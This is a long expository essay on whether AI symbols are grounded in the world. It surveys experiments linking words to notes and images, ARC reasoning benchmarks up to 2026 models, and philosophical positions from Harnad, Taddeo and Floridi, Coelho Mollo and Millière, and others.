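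*G*(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σ_*n* (1/*M*) Σ_(*u* ≠ *v*) [ *s*(*v*_speech | *c_n*(*u*_env)) − *s*(*v*_speech | *c_n*(*v*_env)) ],

where *c_n*(*u*_env) is the *n*th context with the noun *u* in the note. Wu and colleagues used 100 common nouns, *N* = 10 contexts for each, and the *M* = 99 other nouns as mismatches. They repeated everything with five random seeds. If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.02 after the matching note and 0.005 after the note about a toy, that comparison contributes log(0.02 / 0.005) ≈ 1.39.

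In transformers, surprisal after matching notes kept falling during training, while surprisal after mismatched notes soon leveled off. Mamba-2, a state-space model that processes text by updating a running state, showed the same gap. LSTMs, an older kind of network that also updates a running state, showed almost none. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LSTMs compressing everything into their state, with no way to look up an earlier item by its content. Compression cannot be the whole explanation, because Mamba-2 compresses its input too.

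To check whether the models had only memorised which tokens often appear together, the researchers counted how many stretches of 512 tokens contained both tokens of a word, and tested how well the counts predicted that word's gain. In transformers and Mamba-2, the counts predicted the gain well early in training and then less well, even as the gain kept growing. The models were therefore doing more than reflecting how often the tokens appeared together, although they could still have learned the link only from text containing both.

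### The heads that carry the link

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from some positions in the text to others. Wu and colleagues looked for heads that move information from the environment token to the position where the model predicts the speech token. They called a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its measured influence on the loss followed this route. They then set the outputs of these heads to zero in a 12-layer transformer, and did the same with equal numbers of randomly chosen heads for comparison. The table gives the surprisal of the right word after matching notes:

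| Training step | Average number of aggregate heads | Intact model | Aggregate heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

If the logarithms are natural, the rise from 4.77 to 5.62 means the right word's typical probability fell by more than half, from about 0.8% to 0.4%. Both probabilities are low partly because many words can follow "I love this". The aggregate heads were mostly in the middle layers, around the seventh and eighth.

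The researchers had picked the aggregate heads for their influence on the loss, so it is not surprising that disabling them did more damage than disabling random heads. But they had used a similar measure to find "gather" heads, which collect information at the environment token, and disabling those made no significant difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that aggregate heads are responsible for much of the connection between the two tokens.

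The experiment by Wu and colleagues is weaker evidence that the model connects words to the world, because the environment in this version is text. A model that learns that one token predicts another is like Harnad's learner, who finds that two Chinese characters belong together. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can be viewed as a study of symbol binding, or how symbols connect to one another.

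### The same test with photographs

Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Visual Dialog, a collection of questions and answers about photographs, and replaced the notes with patch embeddings from a fixed DINOv2 network. They chose DINOv2 because it was trained without text, whereas CLIP's embeddings already reflect captions. For the mismatched condition, an image generator repainted only the part of the photograph that contained the object.

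The matching picture again lowered surprisal, though by less than the matching notes had. The researchers then looked for aggregate heads that drew at least 90% of their influence from patches inside a box around the object. At step 20,000, disabling these heads had no clear effect beyond disabling random heads, with surprisals of 9.51 and 9.43. By step 300,000, surprisal was 7.69 in the intact model, 7.87 with random heads disabled and 8.40 with the aggregate heads disabled.

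This version answers much of the objection about text, since the causal chain now runs from pixels through particular attention heads to a word. Whether such a chain amounts to reference is a separate question. The evidence is weaker for large models. Wu and colleagues found many heads with the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5, which has seven billion parameters, but they did not systematically test the effect of disabling them.

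### Colour relations from text alone

Language models trained only on text still learn something about how things look. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors that such models assign to colour terms with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. This is probably because people write about colours in ways that reflect their appearance, for example by describing orange as a reddish yellow.

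Relations alone may not determine which colour is which. If a model arranges twelve hues evenly in a circle, rotating the circle by a third keeps every distance the same but moves the point for red to where green was. The 0 and 1 in the exclusive-or task were swapped for the same reason. Real colour space is less regular than a circle, which would rule out many rotations, and a few examples could rule out the rest. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a few examples are enough by giving GPT-3 some that linked words for colours or directions to values in a simple world. The largest version could then apply related words that were not in the examples.

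### How closely the two spaces agree

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that this kind of agreement is general, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis, pictures and texts are partial observations of one underlying reality, and more capable models converge on a common representation of it.

One way to test whether a vision model and a language model represent things similarly is to give pictures to the first and their captions to the second. For each pair, the researcher finds the picture's ten nearest neighbours among the pictures and the caption's ten nearest among the captions, then counts how many pairs appear in both lists. A photograph of a cup that shares three of its ten neighbours with its caption scores 0.3. With 1,024 pairs, chance alone would give about 0.01.

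This method uses only distances inside each space, so rotating a space doesn't change the score. If the rows of *X* are the vectors of one model and *Y* = *XR*, where *R* is a rotation, then *YYᵀ* = *XRRᵀXᵀ* = *XXᵀ*, and every similarity is the same. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which inflates the score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling the captions 500 times to measure how high the best match scores by chance.

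*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that if pictures and texts depict the same world, and the training pairs link the same states of that world, a JEPA trained on the pictures and one trained on the texts will agree up to a rotation. JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting the embedding of one view of something from the embedding of another. Ordinary language models do not train this way, which may be why they match vision models only partly.

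The measured agreement is partial. In the same paper, the language model Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, had an alignment score of 0.154 with vision models, and CLIP's text network scored 0.124. A JEPA with only 109 million parameters scored 0.184. It was trained on text that accompanied 940 million web images, and much of that text probably described the images, so its higher score may come from the text as well as the method.

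Newer language models raised doubts about whether alignment between vision and language models still improves with capability. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it does when the captions are clean and informative. A vision model and a language model trained separately can agree more closely than the two halves of a model trained on matching images and captions, but much less closely than two vision models or two language models do.

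*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that such scores measure agreement only coarsely and do not show where it fails. A vision model and a language model might both place cups near bowls and far from dogs, but disagree about whether a cup on a saucer is closer to a saucer on a cup or to a cup on a table. The household robot would need the finer distinction. Coarse agreement still helps explain why a single linear projection can connect two separately trained models, because the projection mostly just has to align their spaces.

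### The same puzzles as text and as images

Agreement between spaces does not show whether a model uses a concept such as "inside" or "above" to solve a problem. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is one way to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) points out that a solver might get one puzzle right with another strategy, without having the general concept. ConceptARC therefore tests each of 16 concepts in many different puzzles.

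Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave its 480 test grids to three reasoning models, either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images. They also asked each model to state its rule, and then judged by hand whether the rule used the concept that the puzzle's designers intended. The table gives percentages of the 480 grids:

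| Model | Correct, text | Correct, images | Correct, images with Python | Intended rule, images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, were right 73% of the time. The models came close to that with text but fell far below it with images, where they often misjudged even the size of the grid. Access to Python helped o3 by letting it write programs to analyse the image. But all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so their accuracy with images understates how often they had worked out the rule.

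When models receive the puzzles as text, their accuracy overstates how well they grasp the intended rules. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the digit that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This fits the examples, but the digits were arbitrary labels. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude found it by choosing the second-smallest of the digits that appeared least often.

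When the models could use Python, about 27% of the correct text answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did 19% of Claude's. The published figure for people is about 7%, but the researchers could not classify 19% of people's rules. Excluding those rules raises the figure to about 9%, still much lower than the models' rates. The comparison also favours people because they never received the digits that led the models to take shortcuts.

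A further test replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "!" and "&". A symbolic program would run as before, but GPT-5.2's performance depended on which tokens stood for the colours. Its accuracy on ARC's public evaluation puzzles fell from 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs to 63.2% and 67.1%. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the digits. Unfamiliar rows of punctuation may also be harder to process, which would lower accuracy even if the model had learned no shortcut.

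### How 2026 models do

Models have since almost solved the ARC benchmarks. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs them, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 95.8% on their harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took a private set of the original puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on it, up from GPT-5.6's 7.78% in July.

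Images are no longer the obstacle they were for o3. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, scoring it by how its number of moves compared with that of first-time human players. It scored 13.33 when it received the games as text and 47.32 when it received them as images. With a longer time limit, written notes and a memory of past images that it could re-examine, it reached 99.00. This full system scored about the same when text replaced the images. The images are enlarged 64-by-64 grids of flat colour, and the system could also read exact pixel values, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would handle photographs of real scenes, such as a kitchen.

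Some models now write their own symbols while playing games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model's notes, which used a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. In one game it recorded "rotate=(49,18)", which ties the word to the position of the button that rotates something. A wrong entry would make the next move fail, so the game tests the link, much as a locked door tests the predicates that Konidaris's robot learned. The model still learned the word "rotate" from human text.

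A model can score well on puzzles without being able to use their rules in other ways. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five models from earlier in 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 of the original ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, a model also had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, create an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result. The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles but passed all five further tests on 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

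Some of this drop is expected, because a model that passed each test 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. The models' inconsistency is more revealing. When a model had written a correct program but got another test on the same puzzle wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21.1% of the time, so the errors did not come from consistently applying a mistaken rule. The models ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and there was no formal comparison with people on the five tests.

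*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 16 concepts with 1,600 new puzzles, presented as text, each with ten test grids. The best of eight models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right but solved all ten for only 23% of the puzzles. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten for about 1%, so it did apply some rules reliably. It was right 83% of the time on puzzles about centres and 33% on those about counting.

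Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the model represented the puzzles internally. They checked whether puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had more similar representations than puzzles with different operations. This was true 73.4% of the time in the layer where the effect was strongest, compared with 64.5% for puzzles that shared one of the 16 concepts and 50% by chance. The model had formed groupings that no designer specified, but they reflected what happens to an object more than concepts such as "inside". The study did not test whether the model relies on these groupings when it answers.

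## Whether the symbols mean anything to the machine

From Harnad's networks to GPT-6 Astra, nearly every system has relied on people for its words, labels or criteria for success. Taddeo and Floridi argue that a machine's symbols cannot have meanings of their own if people supply any of these.

### The zero semantic commitment condition

Their rule for any proposed solution, the zero semantic commitment condition, has three clauses:

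- **No innate meanings.** The machine may not start with meanings, or with abilities that already depend on meanings.
- **No meanings from outside.** Nobody who already understands symbols may supply the machine with meanings.
- **Other capacities are allowed.** The machine may compute, perceive, move and learn, as long as these capacities do not depend on meanings.

Taddeo and Floridi argued that an explanation of a machine's first meanings is circular if the machine already has some meanings or if someone supplies them. They examined eight proposals, including Harnad's and Sun's, and concluded that all of them presuppose a solution in one of these ways instead of providing one. They accepted that such systems might still work well in practice.

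To test Harnad's proposal, Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot called PERC, which has a video camera and Harnad's layers of icons, categories and names. PERC is supposed to arrive at a category such as "quadruped animal" without help. If its network learns from corrected examples, whoever picks and corrects them has already decided what a quadruped is. If it learns without corrections, it still needs built-in biases about what to group together, and someone has to check whether the groups make sense. DINOv2, for example, learns without labels, but people built in the assumption that a change of colour should not matter.

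PERC could instead use one remembered horse to represent all horses, much as a prototype does in a conceptual space. Taddeo and Floridi reply that something must first have grouped the horses into a class, chosen the representative, and determined whether its four legs or its white coat made it a horse.

Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater had raised a similar objection in 1992, writing that a network's content is always "parasitic on the meanings in the head of the observer". Harnad replied in 1993 that networks were only one candidate for part of a grounded system, that what works is an empirical matter, and that grounding is not the same as meaning. Taddeo and Floridi think this leaves him with a dilemma. If grounding is something less than meaning, his proposal is too general to be very interesting, and if it is supposed to produce meaning, the objection fully applies. But a reliable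 link between the word "cup" and cups is useful even if it falls short of meaning, because the engineering problem requires only that link.

CLARION fails the condition because the programmer chooses its rewards. A reward doesn't describe the cup's handle, and the robot works out for itself which features matter. But the programmer has decided that lifting the cup is a success and dropping it a failure, and every rule CLARION extracts depends on that decision.

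### Would an animal pass?

A frog hatches with eyes and nerves that respond to small, dark, moving things, and it snaps at them. Human infants are also born with biases about what to notice. If such biases count as innate meanings, both frogs and infants violate the condition that forbids innate meanings. The condition would then imply that human words have no meanings of their own, although they are the standard example of symbols that do.

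Taddeo and Floridi can reply that natural selection understands nothing, so what it builds into a frog is not a meaning. They say something similar about sunflowers, which need no semantic resources to turn towards the sun. But on this view, if an engineer copied the frog's circuit into a robot, the same mechanism would meet the condition in the frog and fail it in the robot. Whether a mechanism met the condition would then depend on what made it rather than on what it does.

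Children raise a further difficulty, because they learn most of their words from adults who already understand them. Taddeo and Floridi include "educational" resources among the capacities a machine may have. If a parent may correct a child who calls a bowl a cup, it is hard to see why a programmer may not correct PERC.

The condition makes more sense as a rule for explaining how the first meanings arose, since nobody was there to supply them. It is much less convincing as a test of whether a machine has meanings now, because a machine could get its meanings from people and still have them, as children do.

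### Meanings from a robot's own actions

In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi proposed action-based semantics, a theory meant to satisfy their own rule. It holds that a robot's first meanings are the internal states that its actions put it in. Their example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory. Whenever it turns left, it enters a particular internal state, and a symbol paired with that state becomes a name for turning left. The symbol means the same thing whether FOTOC turns left to avoid a chair, at random or by mistake.

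FOTOC consists of two machines. Machine 1 interacts with the laboratory, and each interaction *e* puts it into a state *S* = *f*(*e*). With its light sensors, it enters *S*(dark) in a dark place and *S*(light) in a light one. Machine 2 deals only with machine 1's states. It attaches a symbol to each, such as "D" to *S*(dark), and produces that symbol again when the state returns. Physical causes produce the states and nobody labels them, so Taddeo and Floridi conclude that the process needs no prior meanings. They add a learning rule and an evolutionary scenario to explain how a population of such robots could develop these abilities and come to share meanings.

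The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka argues that the theory breaks Taddeo and Floridi's own rule. She objects, among other things, that its link between symbols and states is far too liberal. The link depends on the level of abstraction, their term for how finely one distinguishes the states. At a coarse level, FOTOC has one state for all dark places. At a finer level, a dim corner and the inside of a cupboard produce different states, which would get different symbols. If a designer picks the level, the designer also decides what counts as "dark", which is the kind of help that disqualified PERC.

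Taddeo and Floridi argue that similar hardware enters similar states without anyone interpreting them, just as the sunflowers in a field all turn the same way. That is plausible for light sensors, but the same defence would allow PERC's biases, which are also built in.

Bielecka's other main objection is that FOTOC's symbols can never be wrong. Suppose someone tapes over the robot's light sensors in a sunny room. Machine 1 enters *S*(dark), and machine 2 produces "D". A person would say the robot had mistaken a light room for a dark one. But if "D" means the state *S*(dark), it is correct, because the robot is in that state. Bielecka concludes that such symbols are useless to the robot. They also seem to be about the robot's internal states rather than the laboratory, which is a serious defect in a theory of how symbols connect to the world.

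### The vector grounding problem

The possibility of error is central to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, in which Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors inside a language model could be about anything without a person interpreting them. A vector is not an arbitrary token, since its position reflects how people use words. But the model relates it only to other vectors, so it seems no better off than Harnad's learner with the Chinese/Chinese dictionary. They find that researchers use "grounding" in five senses, which the word "cup" can illustrate:

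| Sense of grounding | What it connects "cup" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Cups in the world |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own images of cups and movements for grasping them |
| Relational | Other words, such as "saucer" and "drink" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "cup" |
| Epistemic | Stored knowledge, such as a database entry about cups |

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding is at issue, because the other kinds connect one representation to another without explaining what makes any of them refer to cups. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

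They classify Harnad's solution as sensorimotor, since it connects names to categories and categories to icons. This is a little unfair, because Harnad's icons come from objects that act on the senses. In their view, he doesn't explain what makes an icon represent the object correctly or incorrectly.

They take that account from theories of how brain states come to represent things. According to the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in 2026, a state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire, but it was not selected to do so, and it cannot be mistaken. Cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges, and natural selection preserved them because they do. A cell that fires when there is no edge is therefore failing at its function, which makes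 it wrong. Unlike the rule against innate meanings, this account treats the frog's biases as a source of meaning, and it allows a machine's training to be one too.

### Can training on text supply the history?

A language model's states carry information about the world indirectly. People write about cups partly because of their dealings with cups, so the patterns in their writing reflect facts about cups. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to testimony. Most people have never come near enriched uranium, yet their statements about it refer to it because they learned the term from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model's link to the world depends on people, but they ask whether its states have meanings of their own now, not how it acquired them. Under Taddeo and Floridi's condition, how a system acquired its meanings settles whether they are its own.

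The selection history is harder to find, because a model learning to predict the next word is judged only against text. Coelho Mollo and Millière find it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. People rank the model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. Training then strengthens whatever in the language model produces answers that the second network scores highly.

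If the model outputs "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" before this stage, the sentence is at worst an improbable sequence of words. After this stage, the same output is also a failure at something the model's states were selected for, which is giving true answers, and whether this answer is true depends on where the tower stands.

One weakness is that people reward what they believe, even when it is false. If most of them thought the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, training would reward the model for saying so, and the model's states might then have the function of matching people's beliefs rather than the facts. The same problem arises with the frog. It also snaps at pellets, and natural selection does not clearly settle whether its detector is for flies or for any small, dark, moving thing. This uncertainty over what a state is about does not show that it is about nothing.

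More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text may be enough to ground symbols in a narrow domain. A network trained only on written records of Othello moves developed an internal representation of the board that affects the moves it predicts. Tracking the board improves its predictions, so training would tend to preserve that representation.

### Why images and a body may not help

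If function matters this much, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people perceive and do throughout their lives. A network that learned to continue these recordings would have ample sensorimotor grounding, but it would still be learning from other people's contact with the world, as a language model does.

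They apply the same reasoning to CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. They see nothing in its training that would give its states the function of representing the world, so they consider a text-only model trained on human feedback a better candidate for reference. They are also skeptical of SayCan, a system that connects a language model to a robot. The language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a separate controller carries them out, but the robot's success or failure never changes the language model. They are more confident about a simulated agent that learned new names such as "dax" and received rewards for picking up the right object.

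The verdict on SayCan follows from the theory, but the verdict on CLIP is doubtful. A person usually writes "a cup on a table" because the picture shows one, so CLIP's success in matching captions depends indirectly on whether there was a cup. Human feedback is also connected to the facts only through people's judgements. If those judgements can give a chatbot's states a function, it is unclear why captions cannot give CLIP's states one.

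In a 2026 post on the philosophy site Brains, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that newer robot models, such as Gemini Robotics and the series that includes π0, link perception, action and success during training. Under their theory, such models have a better claim to reference than SayCan, because training keeps the states that help the robot bring about the intended result.

They also suggest that a model's states may represent things that have no name in any human language. A state that is active for most cups, for example, might represent something else that matters for prediction. This would be hard to detect, just as a network's accuracy on digit sums could not reveal that it had swapped its digits.

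Replying to a post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Even a thermostat seems to meet the theory's conditions for content, because its sensor carries information about temperature and its makers chose it for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they do not claim that a system whose states have content must also have understanding or a mind. But their positive answer about language models is then weaker than it sounds.

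### Do language models only bypass the problem?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a question to an answer, using category theory, the mathematics of objects and the mappings between them. On the human route, a person in a situation *h* consults reliable texts and interprets them, which yields a set of propositions, *P*(human). On the other route, the person types a prompt, the model produces text, and the person interprets it, which yields *P*(AI). The model is sound in that situation if

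*P*(AI)(*h*) ⊆ *P*(human)(*h*),

so that it adds nothing the human route would not support. Suppose Alice asks what plants need for photosynthesis, and the texts support light, carbon dioxide and water. A model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. If it adds soil, it is unsound, which is how Floridi and colleagues define a hallucination. A model that refuses to answer contributes the empty set, a subset of every set, so a refusal is always sound.

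An ambiguous prompt makes the test harder. If several situations lead people to type the same words, a safe answer must lie in

⋂ *P*(human)(*h*), taken over every situation *h* that produces the prompt.

Two people might type "Where is Paris?", one meaning the French capital and the other the town in Texas. Neither location is correct for both people, so the model should ask which Paris the person means before answering.

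A model meets the soundness condition when its output agrees with its human sources, whether or not the output is true. Floridi and colleagues count a customer-service chatbot as failing when it writes correct computer code, because its designated sources contain no code. A model that repeats an error in its sources is sound by this definition.

The condition is also stricter than it looks, because the sets contain every answer the model could give, however unlikely. A model that mentions soil once in ten thousand replies is as unsound as one that always does. Language models usually give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so they would be unsound in almost every situation unless the program discards unlikely words. Floridi and colleagues nevertheless say that models are typically sound in a large range of situations. That claim seems to need the extension they outline,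 which uses probabilities.

Neither the soundness condition nor their results about it imply that models lack grounding. Their diagram has an arrow from people to the world, which stands for experience, but the model's route has no such arrow. They also define the step from the model's text to propositions as the user's interpretation. Adding an arrow from a robot to the world would not change the definition of soundness. The diagram therefore illustrates the claim that models depend on human grounding, but the claim needs a separate argument.

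One philosophical argument is that a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that Paris is the capital of France. People can check the sentence against the city, while the model only rearranges sentences. This is a reasonable description of a model that has only text. But people also refer to many things, such as uranium, that they know only from sentences and could not check themselves, which weakens the argument.

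Floridi and colleagues extend the argument to images and robots. They treat the pictures in Wu and colleagues' experiment as further content, so attention heads that link a word to pixels connect two representations without connecting either to the world. But they define content as text that people wrote, which does not cover the image a robot's camera records when a cup falls. The human brain also receives signals from the eyes rather than the objects themselves. Floridi and colleagues answer that people experience the world, while robots process representations of it. The argument then depends on whether grounding requires experience, and no longer on where the data came from. They concede that it is contentious whether a richer connection between sensors and movement could ever be enough.

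### Harnad's view and a middle position

Harnad also thinks that language models lack grounding. In 2024 he wrote that ChatGPT does not understand, but that nobody fully knows how it does so well without understanding. He suggested that, at the scale of a model's training data, language has regularities that help the model, partly because the form of sentences resembles what they describe. Those regularities originally came from people's sensory experience, so he calls the model's indirect grounding parasitic on people's grounding.

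Harnad's answer to the uranium example is that people can learn a word from a description only because they have learned enough other words through their senses. The dictionary studies put the minimum at a few hundred words, and a model trained only on text has learned none that way. He therefore thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière miss the point. The two sides may be answering different questions, since Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that language models can refer to things, while Harnad is asking whether they understand. Someone who cannot tell uranium from lead can still refer to uranium, but understands little about it.

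Harnad's objection applies less strongly to models that also receive images. A vision-language model can discriminate, identify and describe many everyday objects, as his tests require, so its words for those objects may be directly grounded.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a position between the two sides. He argues that reference involves an organised set of abilities, which he calls a referential profile, rather than a single link between a word and a thing. A person who refers to Paris can tell it from other places, answer questions about it, accept corrections and keep to the topic. People cannot inspect one another's minds, so they rely on this kind of performance to judge whether someone is referring to Paris.

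In Rhee's account, people's dealings with Paris shape what they write, and training turns the recurring patterns in their writing into a numerical version of the profile. The model can then connect the Louvre with the French city but not with Paris, Texas. He concludes that a model may have a derivative form of reference without human perception, memory or understanding.

"Derivative" differs from "parasitic" in one respect. The words in a book do nothing until someone reads them, whereas a model's profile of Paris affects what the model writes next, whether or not anyone reads the result. Rhee points to internal features that respond to particular entities as indirect evidence of such profiles. The account is weaker as a reply to Harnad, because if training reproduces the signs by which people recognise reference, those signs become weaker evidence that the model refers as people do.

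### Grounding and felt meaning

Harnad says his tests cannot guarantee subjective meaning, because a robot that passed them might still feel nothing. The case for requiring felt experience begins with what it is like to understand a word. Someone who suddenly understands a sentence in a new language notices a difference, even before acting on it. If a machine has no such experience, it is hard to say how a symbol could mean anything *to* it. Both Müller, who treats the experience as part of understanding, and Floridi and colleagues, who contrast experience with processing, rely on this idea.

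The argument against requiring consciousness for meaning is that people are unaware of much of what they understand. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) describes Anders Søgaard's argument that consciousness cannot be necessary for understanding language, because people can understand language unconsciously. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is still about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them.

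A defender of the requirement can answer that these examples all involve creatures that are conscious at other times. The sleeper's belief might be about Paris partly because of what the sleeper has experienced while awake. The examples show that a meaning need not be felt at every moment, but not that something that never feels anything could have one.

Felt experience is also hard to use as a criterion. Havlík points out that there is no unambiguous test for whether a system understands or only behaves as if it did, and the same is true of feeling. If two robots fetched the right cup equally often, corrected the same mistakes and gave the same explanations, we could not tell from their behaviour that only one of them felt anything. The difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether the robot can suffer, though not to someone who just needs a cup. But the question of suffering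 is about the robot's experience as a whole, and the meaning of "cup" is only a small part of that.
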